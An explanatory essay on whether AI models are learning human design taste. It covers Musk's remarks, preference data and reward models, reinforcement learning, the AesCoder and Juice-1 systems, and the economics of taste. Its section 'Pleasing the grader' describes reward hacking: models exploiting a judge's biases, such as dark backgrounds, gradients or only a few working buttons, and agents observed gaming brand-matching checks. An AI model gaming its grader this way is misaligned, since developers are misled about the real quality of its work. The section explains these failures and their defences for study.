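# Elon Musk's agreement that AI is learning human taste in design

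## What Benji Taylor wrote and what Musk agreed to

In October 2026 the designer Benji Taylor wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that language models are getting good at picking up human taste, and Elon Musk replied "True". Taylor works for Musk's companies, leading design at X and at SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX. Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, and often images, and produce text, code and designs on request, so Taylor was writing about machines doing his own kind of work.

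Many people disagree with Taylor and Musk. According to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), some AI optimists and some AI critics hold that taste is uniquely human and can't be taught to a machine.

No established news outlet appears to have reported the exchange, and the available record is only the gist of Taylor's post and Musk's one-word reply. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) likens X to a live group chat for Silicon Valley's AI obsessives, because the people who make AI news often debate and explain it there before anyone else catches up. People rarely define their terms in a group chat, which makes this exchange hard to interpret because "taste" needs a definition.

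### Taylor and his employer

X hired Taylor in March 2026. He had previously founded Los Feliz Engineering, which made Family, an app for holding cryptocurrency without relying on a bank or exchange. The crypto company Aave bought the firm in 2023, and Taylor became Aave's chief product officer. He then led design at Base, a blockchain network owned by the exchange Coinbase. The Block outlines this career in *Elon Musk taps former Base, Aave exec Benji Taylor to lead design* (2026), which also quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product. Bier had invested in one of Taylor's apps six years earlier and thought it was among the best-designed products he had seen. He said that hiring Taylor took six months of convincing.

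YesPress' *Benji Taylor Joins X to Lead Design* (2026) gives more of his background, but it is a promotional profile and its admiring tone calls for some discounting. It says his remit covers X, xAI and SpaceX, and that he built an iPhone game at fifteen and ran a design studio in London at sixteen. It also says that as a teenager he kept a folder of thousands of saved images, animations and interface designs, which he looked through every day. If that is right, he trained his own eye partly by studying a large number of examples, and he might well find it natural to think that a model could do something similar.

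SpaceXAI began as xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the business took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July. On 4 October a user on X asked Musk whether it might become SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he answered "Yes, we will make that change" but gave no date. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" five days earlier. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Musk's posts from that Sunday morning, in which he wrote "No more AI" and said SI was better. In October the new term covered the same technology that US law already defined as AI, so when Musk wrote "SI" that month, he may have meant nothing more than AI.

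Both men work for a company that sells AI, and its commercial interest extends beyond Grok. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a tool that uses AI to write code for programmers. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had "fallen behind", citing The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders. On 7 October, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of Musk's own products would run on other companies' models, including the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. Anthropic, the rival that makes Claude, has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). SpaceX therefore stands to gain if customers come to believe that AI in general has taste, whether or not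 Grok does.

This is a reason to want better evidence than their word, but not to think them wrong. Taylor also has an interest in saying the opposite, since if models are acquiring taste, what he sells as a designer is becoming less scarce.

### What Musk has said at greater length

Musk often endorses other people's posts with a single word. A "True" from him doesn't show how much thought he gave the post or which part of it he meant. His longer statements are a better guide to his view.

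In late August 2026, Musk told Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web-development company Vercel, that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. That forecast includes the design of websites and apps, and it implies that AI had not yet reached that level when he made it. Taylor made a weaker claim about the present, that models are getting good at this.

Musk then made several remarks about entertainment. In early October he wrote "I love SI slopcore". "Slop" is the usual insult for cheap, mass-produced AI output, and "-core" makes it a genre, as in "normcore". On 10 October, in an interview at an event called X Takeover, he said slop-core was a misnomer and the right name was "awesome-core". The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk admits he might be suffering from AI-delusions* has the fullest version of what he said next. Musk said AI music is really good and added,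 "It just shows taste, and you're like, 'Wow, AI can do good taste?'"

In the same interview, Musk said he had suffered "AI or SI psychosis" about half a dozen times during the year. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says He Has Had 'Cyber Psychosis' Half a Dozen Times* (2026) connects the phrase to his belief that AI can understand beauty and good taste. Some experts use "AI psychosis" for cases in which a chatbot feeds a person's delusions, sometimes with terrible results. According to Landymore's *Elon Musk Says He's Been Struggling With AI Psychosis* (2026), people also use it to mock technology executives who believe every claim about AI, and some of those executives have adopted it as a boast. Musk seems to have meant something close to the boast, referring to moments when a machine did something he had assumed it couldn't.

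According to *马斯克：AI开始懂得什么是美了，这比会写代码更惊人*, the financial news site 华尔街见闻's short Chinese summary of a Musk clip, he used to think of AI as good for rule-based work such as logic and software, but now counts AI-made music videos among the twenty best he has ever seen and thinks AI grasps beauty and harmony well enough to affect the emotions directly. He returned to the theme on 18 November, when he replied to a video of Claudia, an AI-generated singer, with the words "Super intelligence will hack your limbic system". The limbic system is a group of brain structures involved in emotion. Landymore (2026) called the reply a "breathless endorsement" in *Elon Musk Short Circuits After Grimes Calls Out His Obsession*.

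These remarks make it fairly clear that Musk meant his "True", but they are weaker evidence that he was right about design. From October on he was talking about songs, videos and performers, whose whole purpose is to please an audience. A payroll form or a settings menu also has to work and fit with the screens around it. His evidence is also limited to his own enjoyment.

Some of the taste that impressed Musk may also have come from the people who selected the AI music videos he saw. Before a video reaches him, somebody has written the request, probably thrown away some bad results and kept a good one, and other people have liked it enough to pass it on. Finding out how much of the taste was theirs would require looking at what the model makes before anyone selects from it.

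The press mostly mocked Musk and his vocabulary. The A.V. Club called the music a "soulless synth-din". Landymore suggested that taking the "super intelligence" label seriously might be a sign of disordered thinking. In the design press, May (2026) argued in *Elon Musk's attempts to rebrand AI slop are hilarious* that no amount of renaming would repair AI's reputation. Like Musk's "True", these jokes are little evidence of whether a model can tell a good layout from a bad one.

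### What taste means

Taste is the ability to tell better from worse in look, sound or style, and to choose accordingly. In interface design, it often depends on very small details. According to YesPress, one of Taylor's pet peeves is an animation that needlessly duplicates an element already on the screen. He compares a neglected corner of an app to a dirty bathroom in a fancy restaurant. Anyone could turn the complaint about duplicates into a rule and check designs against it, but it is much harder to write a rule for how playful an app can be before it becomes tiresome. That sort of restraint is also part of good design, according to Taylor's profile.

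The definition doesn't specify who judges what is better. In April, Anthropic advertised its model Opus 4.7 as "more tasteful", and a spokesperson told Axios this meant that its outputs come closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". By that standard the judge is an expert, whereas at X Takeover it was Musk, and in a public vote it would be whoever took part. A typographer and a thousand passers-by can easily prefer different posters, so a model that learned to please the passers-by would have learned human taste in one sense while disappointing the typographer. In his post, at least in outline, Taylor treats human taste as a single standard.

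Some people define taste more strictly. The technology writer M.G. Siegler imagines a machine that knows every Spanish word and runs through endless combinations of them. It would eventually produce *Don Quixote*, along with countless other versions of the book, and something would have to pick the definitive one. A machine would rely on its algorithms and data. A person would go by "gut instinct", by how one version felt next to the others, and Siegler calls that taste. The example is useful because it shifts the difficulty from making things to choosing among them. But if taste requires a gut feeling by definition, then a model without feelings lacks taste however well it chooses, and no experiment could show otherwise. An experiment could test for taste under the plainer definition, which requires only telling better from worse and choosing accordingly.

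### Predicting, producing and deciding

People who say that AI is learning taste in design tend to run together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One interpretation is that models can predict what people will like. For example, a model could be asked which of two versions of a checkout page most people would prefer. If its answers match people's actual choices much more often than chance would, it can predict preferences, at least for checkout pages, even if it can't design one.

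Another is that models can produce work that people like. To test this, people compare the model's checkout page with one from a human designer or an older model. Predicting what people like and producing it are related but separate skills, and some good critics can't draw. Prediction does help a model produce good work, because the model can make fifty drafts and keep the one it predicts people will like best, but if all fifty are dull, it will keep a dull one. A model might also make attractive pages by staying close to conventions that appear thousands of times in its training data, yet be unable to pick the better of two unconventional pages.

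The remaining claim is that models now decide, meaning that people leave design choices to them. This is a claim about people and organisations at least as much as about models. A company can hand its choices to a model with mediocre taste because the model is cheap and quick. It can also keep every choice with a human designer whose taste is worse than the model's, out of habit or because somebody has to answer for the result. In a case between these two, someone who asks a coding tool for a settings page and accepts the first version with barely a look has let the model choose the spacing and colours, though nobody made that a policy. Finding out how common any of this is requires looking at how people work, because a test of a model's visual judgment doesn't measure it.

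"Picking up human taste" most naturally describes predicting what people will prefer. A generous reading also includes producing designs, on the assumption that a model that has absorbed people's preferences will reflect them in what it makes. Neither reading includes making design decisions, so reporting that Musk agreed AI now makes them adds a claim that, as far as the record shows, Taylor did not make and Musk did not endorse. Musk's August forecast that AI will be able to do anything digital comes closer, but people would still have to choose to rely on that ability.

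His own company was still looking for people to do this work. SpaceXAI's *Exceptional Designer [Spain]*, a job advertisement that has since closed, offered between $180,000 and $400,000 a year, plus equity. According to the advertisement, all employees were expected to be hands-on.

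## The view that models are learning taste, and how they are trained to

People who think models are learning taste usually argue that a designer's taste shows in her choices, such as picking one typeface over another. With enough choices on record, a computer can work out what the chosen designs tend to have in common and use that to predict the next choice. If it predicts well, they argue, it can tell better designs from worse and so choose between them.

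On this view, models can learn taste even if nobody can explain it. Designers often can't say why they prefer one layout to another, but a program that learns from examples can do without the explanation. Software has been recognising faces for years, though most people couldn't write down the rule by which they recognise a friend's face. The blogger emnudge (2026) calls taste "the thing we've yet to fully describe", a name people give to judgments that would be hard work to explain, and writes that "the robots are coming for it".

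Human taste also seems to come from training. In *Developing Taste*, the design engineer Emil Kowalski calls it "a trained instinct" and advises designers to develop it by looking at a lot of excellent work, figuring out why it feels good, making things, and getting criticism from the right people. A model's training has rough counterparts to all of this, since it includes enormous amounts of existing design, written criteria, and many graded attempts. Kowalski makes no claim about machines. But if he is right about where taste comes from, anyone who denies that models can have it should be able to say which part of the process models can't go through.

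Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, a company that supplies AI labs with human feedback, makes the boldest version of the case. In Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*, he says, "It is inevitable that we will get models with taste very soon." He bases this on seeing models improve every few months at things Surge teaches them that people took to be intrinsically human, such as creativity and serendipity. Chen thinks somebody still has to teach models what to care about, which is the service he sells. He disagrees with the many people in the industry who expect a clever enough model to reason its way to tasteful work.

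A small version of this process is easy to try at home. In *Get AI to Design Stuff You Actually Like*, Nest (2026) recommends asking a chatbot for ten mockups of the same thing in wildly different styles and telling it which ones you love and hate. The chatbot then describes your taste in plain words, and if you agree with the description, it makes five new mockups to match. Nest's example is a to-do list app. The learning happens entirely within the conversation and doesn't change the underlying model, but the chatbot infers your preferences from your picks, which is what the labs want to do on a much larger scale.

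I think the weakest step is recording people's choices. In *Can AI make an iPhone?*, the blogger benn imagines three meetings with Steve Jobs before the iPhone existed. In the first, you have to invent the device. In the second, the designer Jony Ive shows you eighty possible iPhones and you have to pick the right one. In the third, an engineer proposes adding two tasteful arrow keys to the single button, and you have to refuse. benn suspects that refusing is the hardest and most important part, because making something good takes the same restraint hundreds of times. A record of which poster people chose captures the kind of choice made in the second meeting. In principle, someone could record the refusals too, since each one is a choice between the product with a feature and the product without it. But it's much easier to ask a designer to compare two finished screens than to record everything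 she turns down over two years.

### What the makers of models claim

Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4.7 as "more tasteful" and promised better interfaces, slides and documents, but gave no score for this. In the same announcement, it said the model could take in images of about 3.75 megapixels, more than three times the limit of earlier Claude models. Sharper vision isn't taste, but a model can't learn that a misaligned label looks wrong unless it can see the misalignment.

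The makers of the newest models talk less about taste than about professional standards. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* promises "professional-grade spreadsheets, slides, and docs that are ready to use". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model as the company's best for designing objects "for the real world and on screens", including hardware parts, animations and interactive 3D worlds. Its benchmark table covers coding, finance-style knowledge work, robotics, protein design and several other fields, but includes no test of whether a design looks good. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts coding, reasoning and vision first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards" and has a heading for interactive web design.

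These claims are about producing good work, and they fit what Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios in April, when the standard was an experienced practitioner's judgment. They are also more modest than Musk's remarks about beauty, since a slide deck can meet an industry standard without anyone admiring it.

Some smaller companies focus entirely on taste. Taste Labs, a start-up that came out of stealth in June 2026 with $18.5 million and a team of 20, describes its work as "making the unverifiable verifiable, starting with design". Models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check whether a proof holds or a program passes its tests. Nobody has an equivalent check for a homepage, and Taste Labs wants to supply one that is good enough to train on. In F4 Fund's *We're on a mission to end AI slop*, the company says that AI has "cracked objective domains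 like coding" but "still has a taste problem".

According to AI Engineer's *AI training data and design evaluation infrastructure*, Taste Labs sells AI labs records of people's preferences, the reasoning behind them, grading criteria, and simulated tasks where a model can practise and be graded. Its founder, Thais Castello Branco, wants models to recognise poor work before they adapt to anyone's individual taste. That order makes sense because people who disagree about which of two good posters is better may still agree that a third has illegible text. Castello Branco also hopes to raise standards without imposing one style on everyone, according to Solo Founders' *We're going to get used to slop and start thinking it's normal*.

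### Collecting the choices

Training for taste starts with a model that can already write a web page. It has learned from a vast number of existing pages, most of them ordinary, and according to Fast Company, the labs' later training has mostly aimed at "a best average". The resulting pages are competent and a bit dull. To improve them, developers need a record of what good design looks like, most commonly preference data, which shows which of two or more outputs people liked better.

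At Surge, experts look at pairs of outputs side by side, rate them and comment on them. Fast Company gives the example of poets comparing poems, but designers do the same with homepage layouts. Comparisons have an advantage over marks out of ten, because one designer's seven may be another's five, but both can still say which page they prefer.

The people who manage the training data decide who the experts are, what instructions they get, whether they see layouts side by side or in a carousel, and whose votes count for more. Nick Heiner, who leads Surge's work on training environments, says the company may have one group of experts review another and demote reviewers who do the job badly. He concludes that a model ends up with the taste of both the experts and the people who manage the data. The "human taste" a model learns therefore depends partly on who chose the experts.

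Ordinary users supply preference data too. ChatGPT sometimes shows them two answers to the same question so that they can pick the better one. benn explains that each vote nudges the model towards answers like the winner. Taste Labs is more selective, vetting people for aesthetic judgment and letting them nominate others. Amplify Partners, one of its investors, says the company's tools collect "judgment, not preference". The distinction may be less sharp than it sounds, since a judgment that one page is better than another reaches the computer in the same form as a preference. benn also noticed a game on the company's website in which visitors pick the designs they like and are congratulated on their taste whatever they choose.

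Contra, a hiring platform for creative professionals, set up a business this year that connects them with AI developers. Its chief executive says that those at the high end of their fields earn roughly $50 to $250 an hour for this work. Figma, which makes design software, instead collects examples that its own designers consider "great" or merely "good".

### Turning choices into a score

Developers use people's choices between pages to train a reward model, a program that scores any output for how much people would probably like it. This lets them score pages that nobody has compared yet. The training data shows which page won each comparison but not what score a page should get. Developers adjust the model until its scores fit the results.

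The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If pages A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives page A a score of 1.2 and page B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(-0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/(1 + 0.45) is about 0.69. The model therefore predicts that a person would choose A about 69% of the time. The prediction would be 50% if the scores were equal and 88% if they differed by 2.

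A designer then chooses A. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the choice, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. Here the loss is -ln(0.69), or about 0.37. If the designer had chosen B, which the model gave a 31% chance, the loss would have been about 1.17. After each comparison, the training program adjusts the reward model slightly to reduce the loss, raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the losing page, so in this example the scores would move more than twice as far for a choice of B as for a choice of A. Over many thousands of comparisons, features associated with winning pages come to raise the score.

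The formula uses only the gap between scores. Pages scoring 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a high score doesn't mean a page is good in any absolute sense. If every recorded pair consisted of two mediocre pages, the reward model could become excellent at picking the better one. The formula also gives each page one score for everybody, so it can't account for groups of people who want different things.

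### Training the model to score higher

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a grade for each attempt and becomes more likely to produce the kind of work that earned a high grade. In one common method, the language model writes several pages for the same request and the training program compares their scores. If four pages score 60, 70, 70 and 80, the average is 70 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. Each page's grade is the number of standard deviations it scored above or below the average, so the best page gets +1.4, the worst gets -1.4 and the two in the middle get zero. The program then makes every step that led to the best page a little more likely and every step that led to the worst a little less likely.

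Under this method, the model learns nothing from a page that only matches its usual standard. It improves only when some of its attempts are better than others and the grader can identify the better ones. This is one reason predicting taste helps with producing it, and also why a model whose attempts all look alike is hard to improve.

Developers have simpler options. They can train the model to imitate only the highest-scoring page for each request. Or they can use direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model once they have the pairs. They score each page by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since training began, then put the winner's and loser's scores into the same kind of formula as before.

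### Grading a page that has to work

An interface has to look right as well as work, but its code doesn't show how it will look. In *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, Zieminski (2026) gave the new Claude seven graphic and motion design briefs on the day of its release and found that it "designs blind", writing coordinates without seeing where they put things. Sending back a single screenshot fixed most of the faults. The model couldn't watch motion either, so Zieminski suggests giving it a strip of frames.

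Training can include the same correction. A program runs the code in a browser, takes a screenshot and passes it to a model that grades it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This model judge replaces human graders, who would be too slow and expensive for the hundreds of thousands of pages that a model may write during training.

A good rubric is hard to write because, as emnudge says, designers find it much easier to judge than to explain. In *AI Evals for Designers*, Gottlob (2026) advises them to grade some examples by gut first, then derive the rubric from those grades, writing each line as pass or fail with examples of both. Gottlob also advises them to build a set of reference examples and check that different reviewers apply the lines in the same way. Benji Taylor's complaint about duplicated animations would be easy to turn into a line of a rubric.

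### AesCoder

*Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of such training for visual design. The researchers, from Microsoft Research Asia and two Chinese universities, trained two small models, AesCoder-4B and AesCoder-7B, to write better-looking web pages and charts. The models have about 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Some of the models they were compared with have hundreds of billions.

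In the first stage, the small models imitated 358,000 examples, made up of 158,000 charts and 200,000 web pages, all written by larger models. For each web page request, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, a large Chinese model, each wrote a page. GPT-5 looked at both results and scored them, and the researchers kept the higher-scoring one.

In the second stage, the models practised on 20,000 new requests, writing eight pages for each. A program checked that the code was valid. GPT-5 graded a screenshot of each page out of 100, with 40 points for following the request, 30 for looks and readability, and 30 for structure. An agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, clicked on up to three elements of the page to see whether they worked. The researchers gave the screenshot grade a weight of 0.8 in the total score and the other two checks 0.1 each. This stage took about a week on one machine with eight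 processors, so a university laboratory could use the method.

They measured progress on 840 web page requests, again with GPT-5 grading screenshots out of 100.

| Model | Before training | After imitating examples | After graded practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesCoder-4B | 73.3 | 78.1 | 81.9 |
| AesCoder-7B | 46.3 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

The 7B model started far behind and gained about 32 points from imitation and fewer than 3 from practice. For the 4B model, the two stages contributed almost equally. Much of what looks like acquired taste here is therefore skilled copying, which is roughly how Kowalski tells people to begin. Practice did more for function, raising the 4B model's successful interactions per page from 0.62 to 1.04. That is still not many, although the clicking agent's mistakes also lowered the figure.

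Screenshots seem to have helped. When Xiao and colleagues had the grader read the code instead of looking at the page, and dropped the clicking agent, the 4B model scored only about 79.0. But the comparison favoured screenshots, because the final test also used them, with the same judge, so a model trained under those conditions was likely to do better.

The same problem affects the headline gain of 8.7 points. With GPT-5 doing the grading, AesCoder-4B scored slightly higher than GPT-5, 81.9 against 81.0. This might mean that the tiny model had become better than its teacher at web design, or that it had learned very precisely what its teacher rewards. The researchers also had people compare AesCoder's pages with other models' pages on 100 requests. AesCoder won more than 55% of the time against two open models with about 30 billion parameters, and close to half the time against GPT-5 and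 Claude Sonnet 4. The raters were professors and graduate students, so the result is weak evidence of what working designers would think. But the improvement was more than an artefact of the grading, since people also tended to prefer the small model's pages to those of models several times its size.

GPT-5 picked the examples and graded the practice using criteria that the researchers wrote, so no human preferences went directly into the training. Any taste AesCoder has came from people indirectly, through a larger model that had learned from them earlier. This is encouraging for the argument that taste is learnable, since it suggests that once one model has some taste, others can acquire it easily, though it also means they can learn that model's mistakes.

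### Juice-1

On 4 December 2026, MagicPath, a company that makes AI design tools, released Juice-1, which its chief executive Pietro Schirano calls "the first design taste model". It has 27 billion parameters and turns a short brief into a finished web page, including photographs it generates. Schirano's theory of training is almost the opposite of AesCoder's. He argues that models trained on huge amounts of data converge on the average of human work, and says that Juice-1 was trained on very few designs.

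MagicPath reports that 92% of Juice's pages were free of slop, against 67% for the next best model, in a comparison with four rivals that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Sulat News' *MagicPath’s Juice-1 design taste model, hands-on* (2026) points out that the company chose the 23 prompts, built the judge and reported the result. MagicPath says its judge agrees with expert designers 82% of the time, but outsiders can't use the judge, so they can't repeat the test. The article's writer, JP Caparas, tried Juice on three briefs. On the first run, it ignored a request for "four more pieces" on a shop page and left checkerboard backgrounds behind two product photos. A second run had neither fault. Work that varies this much between runs would need close checking, though three briefs are too few to show how often it happens.

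Neither system comes from one of the big labs, which publish much less about how they train for design. The public evidence that their models are improving is mostly testimony. Ben Blumenrose, an investor and designer with twenty years' experience, told Fast Company that AI website designs are "five times better" than those of a year earlier. He can still recognize them, but expects this to become very hard within six months to a year.

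### Pleasing the grader

A reward model or model judge only approximates what people like, and training pushes the language model towards high scores whether or not people would agree with them. Suppose a judge gives pages with dark backgrounds five points too many, perhaps because the dark pages in its training data happened to be better. The language model can gain five points by making the layout clearer or by making the background black, which takes only one line of code. After enough training, its pages will be dark and the developers will see scores five points higher, even if the layouts are no clearer.

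Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any intent to cheat. If a model writes eight pages and the grader picks the best, the winner will tend to be good, overrated by the grader, or both. Training repeats that selection thousands of times and leads the model towards designs unlike any that people compared, where the grader's scores are close to guesswork.

According to AI Engineer, Taste Labs has already seen reward hacking in research on agents that rebuild web pages to match a brand. Making the grader stricter leaves less room for tricks but stifles the design. An agent might well pass a test of whether the page matches by copying the brand's colours and logo everywhere, even though designers would hate the result.

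Xiao and colleagues included the effective use of modern features "such as lighting, transparency, and gradients" in AesCoder's criteria for judging looks. Blumenrose mentions "gradients, gradients, gradients" when he lists the signs by which he recognises an AI-made site. There's no evidence that this rubric influenced the sites he sees, but a reasonable-sounding criterion, applied to hundreds of thousands of pages, could easily lead a model to add a decoration by default.

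Xiao and colleagues show that their models' rewards climbed steadily during training and take this as a sign of "stable and informative feedback". But rewards would climb in the same way if the models were learning only what the judge favors, so the comparison with human raters is better evidence of whether the models are learning taste.

Developers have several defences, and AesCoder used some of them. It included the clicking agent because a judge that sees only screenshots will reward a beautiful page whose buttons do nothing. Under the agent's instructions, typing into a search box earned a point only if the page changed when the agent then pressed the search button. But working buttons had a weight of just 0.1, so they counted for much less than good looks. A model could also, in theory, learn to make only the three most prominent elements work.

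Another defence is a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before practice began. The training program compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to the same text and lowers the reward as they diverge. This makes the model less likely to produce odd designs just to score a few extra points. It also holds back real improvement, so developers have to choose how strong to make the penalty. Xiao and colleagues used a weak one, with a coefficient of 0.001.

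The most dependable defence is to collect new human judgments. Developers can have people compare the model's latest pages, find the ones that the grader overrates, and add those comparisons to the grader's training data. They can also keep a group of human raters, or a different judge, out of training and use it only for the final test. Taste Labs argues for using preferences that experts have curated and checking their quality carefully, and Heiner says that Surge plans to keep experts in the process even if Chen's prediction about taste comes true.

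This assumes that people's preferences don't change. Axios ends its article by asking whether models will make more of what people prefer, or people will come to prefer more of what models make. Castello Branco has the same worry about slop: "We're going to get used to slop and start thinking it's normal". If she is right, new human ratings would gradually shift towards what models already produce. A grader trained on those ratings would agree with people increasingly often, even if the designs didn't improve.

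## The view that AI makes human taste more valuable

In mid-February 2026 Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on X that taste would become even more important in the age of AI. He argued that once anyone can make anything, "the big differentiator is what you choose to make". Two days later Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called taste "a new core skill". People who hold this view accept that AI can produce programs and graphics cheaply, but they think the ability to judge what to make and which version to keep will be scarce. *Is taste a 'new core skill'?* (2026), a Business Insider report on the debate, quotes a Google engineer who agreed that AI will make anything but added that "it takes human taste to decide if it's worth keeping".

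Huxiu's *当我们谈论品味的时候，到底在谈论什么？* (2026) points out that these people had different choices in mind. Graham meant deciding what to make. Brockman meant that more and more jobs would consist of sifting, ranking and setting priorities. Dane Knecht, the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, meant engineering trade-offs, such as whether to cut a feature. "Building is easy now," Knecht wrote, and the hard part is knowing what to build and what not to. This is close to benn's point about refusing the arrow keys. The essay's writer made short films with AI in 2024 and used to blame disappointing results on the technology. The clips now have few obvious faults, but the writer still doesn't feel like sharing them.

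Graham has held a version of this view since at least 2002, when he wrote in *Taste for Makers* that the recipe for great work is "very exacting taste, plus the ability to gratify ...". If AI now supplies much of the ability, people still have to supply the taste. Graham also urged readers to admit that "there is such a thing as good and bad design", because then they could study it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Have good taste?*, nearly reverses this argument by saying the essay claimed that taste is not objective. Graham's position is a little awkward today, since anything people can study in detail is also promising material for training a model.

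Brandon Jacoby, a designer who has done much the same job as Benji Taylor, also makes this case. He led design across X's core product, including payments and messaging, before leaving in 2025, and he launched an independent studio called Kainoa in July 2026. Axios' *Former X design lead launches independent studio* reports his view that AI can speed up execution, but human judgment is still needed to decide what is worth building, what it should feel like and how to make it memorable. "AI ... lowers the floor, certainly, but the ceiling is always getting higher," he says. In other words, more people can get started, but the best work keeps improving.

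Jacoby and Taylor could both be right about a lot. A model might learn which spacing and colours people like and still be unable to pick the next product a payments company should launch. They seem to disagree about how a product should feel, which is a large part of taste in interface design. Jacoby also sells his own judgment as a consultant. He says his consulting revenue since leaving X has passed seven figures, which is evidence that clients will still pay for an experienced designer, though they may be paying for his reputation as well as his taste.

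### Why cheap production can raise the value of taste

Economists call two things complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people usually want more of the other. Kowalski makes a similar argument about taste, using cars as an example. The first buyers didn't care about a car's colour or silhouette, because the alternative was a horse. Once every car worked, the details mattered more, and he thinks software has reached the same stage.

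Suppose a designer charges $800 a day and takes half a day to draw one concept for an app's home screen. Eighty concepts would take her 40 days and cost $32,000. Choosing the best would take one more day and make up about 2% of the total bill. If a model draws all eighty for $10, the bill falls to $810, and choosing makes up nearly 99% of it.

Her day of choosing becomes more valuable because she has more concepts to choose from. Its bigger share of the bill doesn't add value, since she still charges $800 for it. At $400 a concept, the client might have ordered only three. Suppose the amount a concept would earn the client follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000. On average, the best of three would earn about $850 more than a typical concept, and the best of eighty about $2,430 more.

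No designer picks the best concept every time. If the correlation between her judgments and what the concepts would earn is 0.9, she captures 90% of those gains, or about $760 with three concepts and $2,180 with eighty. A designer with weaker judgment, at a correlation of 0.5, would capture about $420 and $1,210. Better judgment was therefore worth an extra $340 when concepts were expensive and is worth an extra $970 now that they are cheap. This example supports Graham's claim that choice is the big differentiator, even though both designers have lost the drawing work.

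These sums hold only if the model's concepts are as good and as varied as the designer's. If all eighty look much alike, she gains little by choosing among them. People who praise taste often cite the record producer Rick Rubin, who says he has "no technical ability" in music and that he is paid for "the confidence that I have in my taste". In *But where does taste come from?*, Lemmer-Webber replies that Rubin and Steve Jobs were choosing among practitioners who had exceptional taste themselves. Someone who directs a language model has no such help: "Your practitioner is the averages." If the model's typical concept would earn $1,500 less than the designer's, her pick from eighty would earn only $680 more than her own typical concept. That is slightly worse than her pick from three drawn by hand, though still much cheaper.

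Lemmer-Webber also argues that taste has to come from doing the work, including the failures and the happy accidents. Graham and Kowalski make similar arguments about practice and homework. If they are right, and models take over the drawing, fewer beginners will develop taste. Taste would then become more valuable partly because fewer people had it.

### If models can choose too

The argument from complements works only if AI doesn't also supply the taste. Cheaper printers help people who sell ink, unless the printers make their own. Developers who train reward models are trying to build a machine that chooses. This view depends on a limit to how well AI can do that, so it conflicts with the first view, in which there is no such limit.

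Suppose that, in the example, a model can also judge the eighty concepts, with a correlation of 0.8, for a few cents. It would capture about $1,940. The designer would still capture more, $2,180, but the client would be paying her $800 for an extra $240 and would probably stop hiring her. If the product were much bigger and the standard deviation were $10,000, her better judgment would bring in about $2,400 more than the model's, and she would be well worth hiring. Human taste can therefore keep its value after models learn to choose, but that value depends on the gap between the person's judgment and the model's, multiplied by what is at stake. For ordinary work, a small gap may not cover a designer's fee for the day.

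Some people in the industry expect the gap to close, or think it already has. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, wrote in February that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had shown him something that felt like taste. He later added, "If an AI can train on it, it can learn it." Nan Yu, head of product at the software company Linear, wrote that "you probably don't have better taste than AI", though he thought people had plenty of other distinctly human things to contribute.

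Su (2026), in *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, compares taste to "prompt engineering", the skill of wording requests so that a model gives useful results. Two years earlier, journalists had called it the durable profession of the future. The reasoning, much like that for taste, was that engineers were typing more prompts and good prompts were hard to write, so prompt experts would dominate the field. But the models got better at understanding clumsy requests, and hardly anyone mentions the profession now. Su's comparison is a good warning against assuming that whatever AI does badly this year will stay scarce, but it fits some kinds of taste better than others. Throwing out a model's ugly layouts makes up for a weakness in the model, as prompt engineering did, but deciding that an app should exist at all doesn't obviously do so.

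Brockman's own account of work at OpenAI casts some doubt on the proviso, because it includes two cases in which people had judgment to offer and did better by holding it back. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, he describes how a model helped to design the company's Jalapeño chip. With a month to go, the team let the model make more changes instead of studying those it had already made. When they read the changes afterwards, they found many that had been on their own list but that they would never have got to. He also says that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions showing its models the right way to do things there, and that a number of these now make the newest model, Astra, perform worse.

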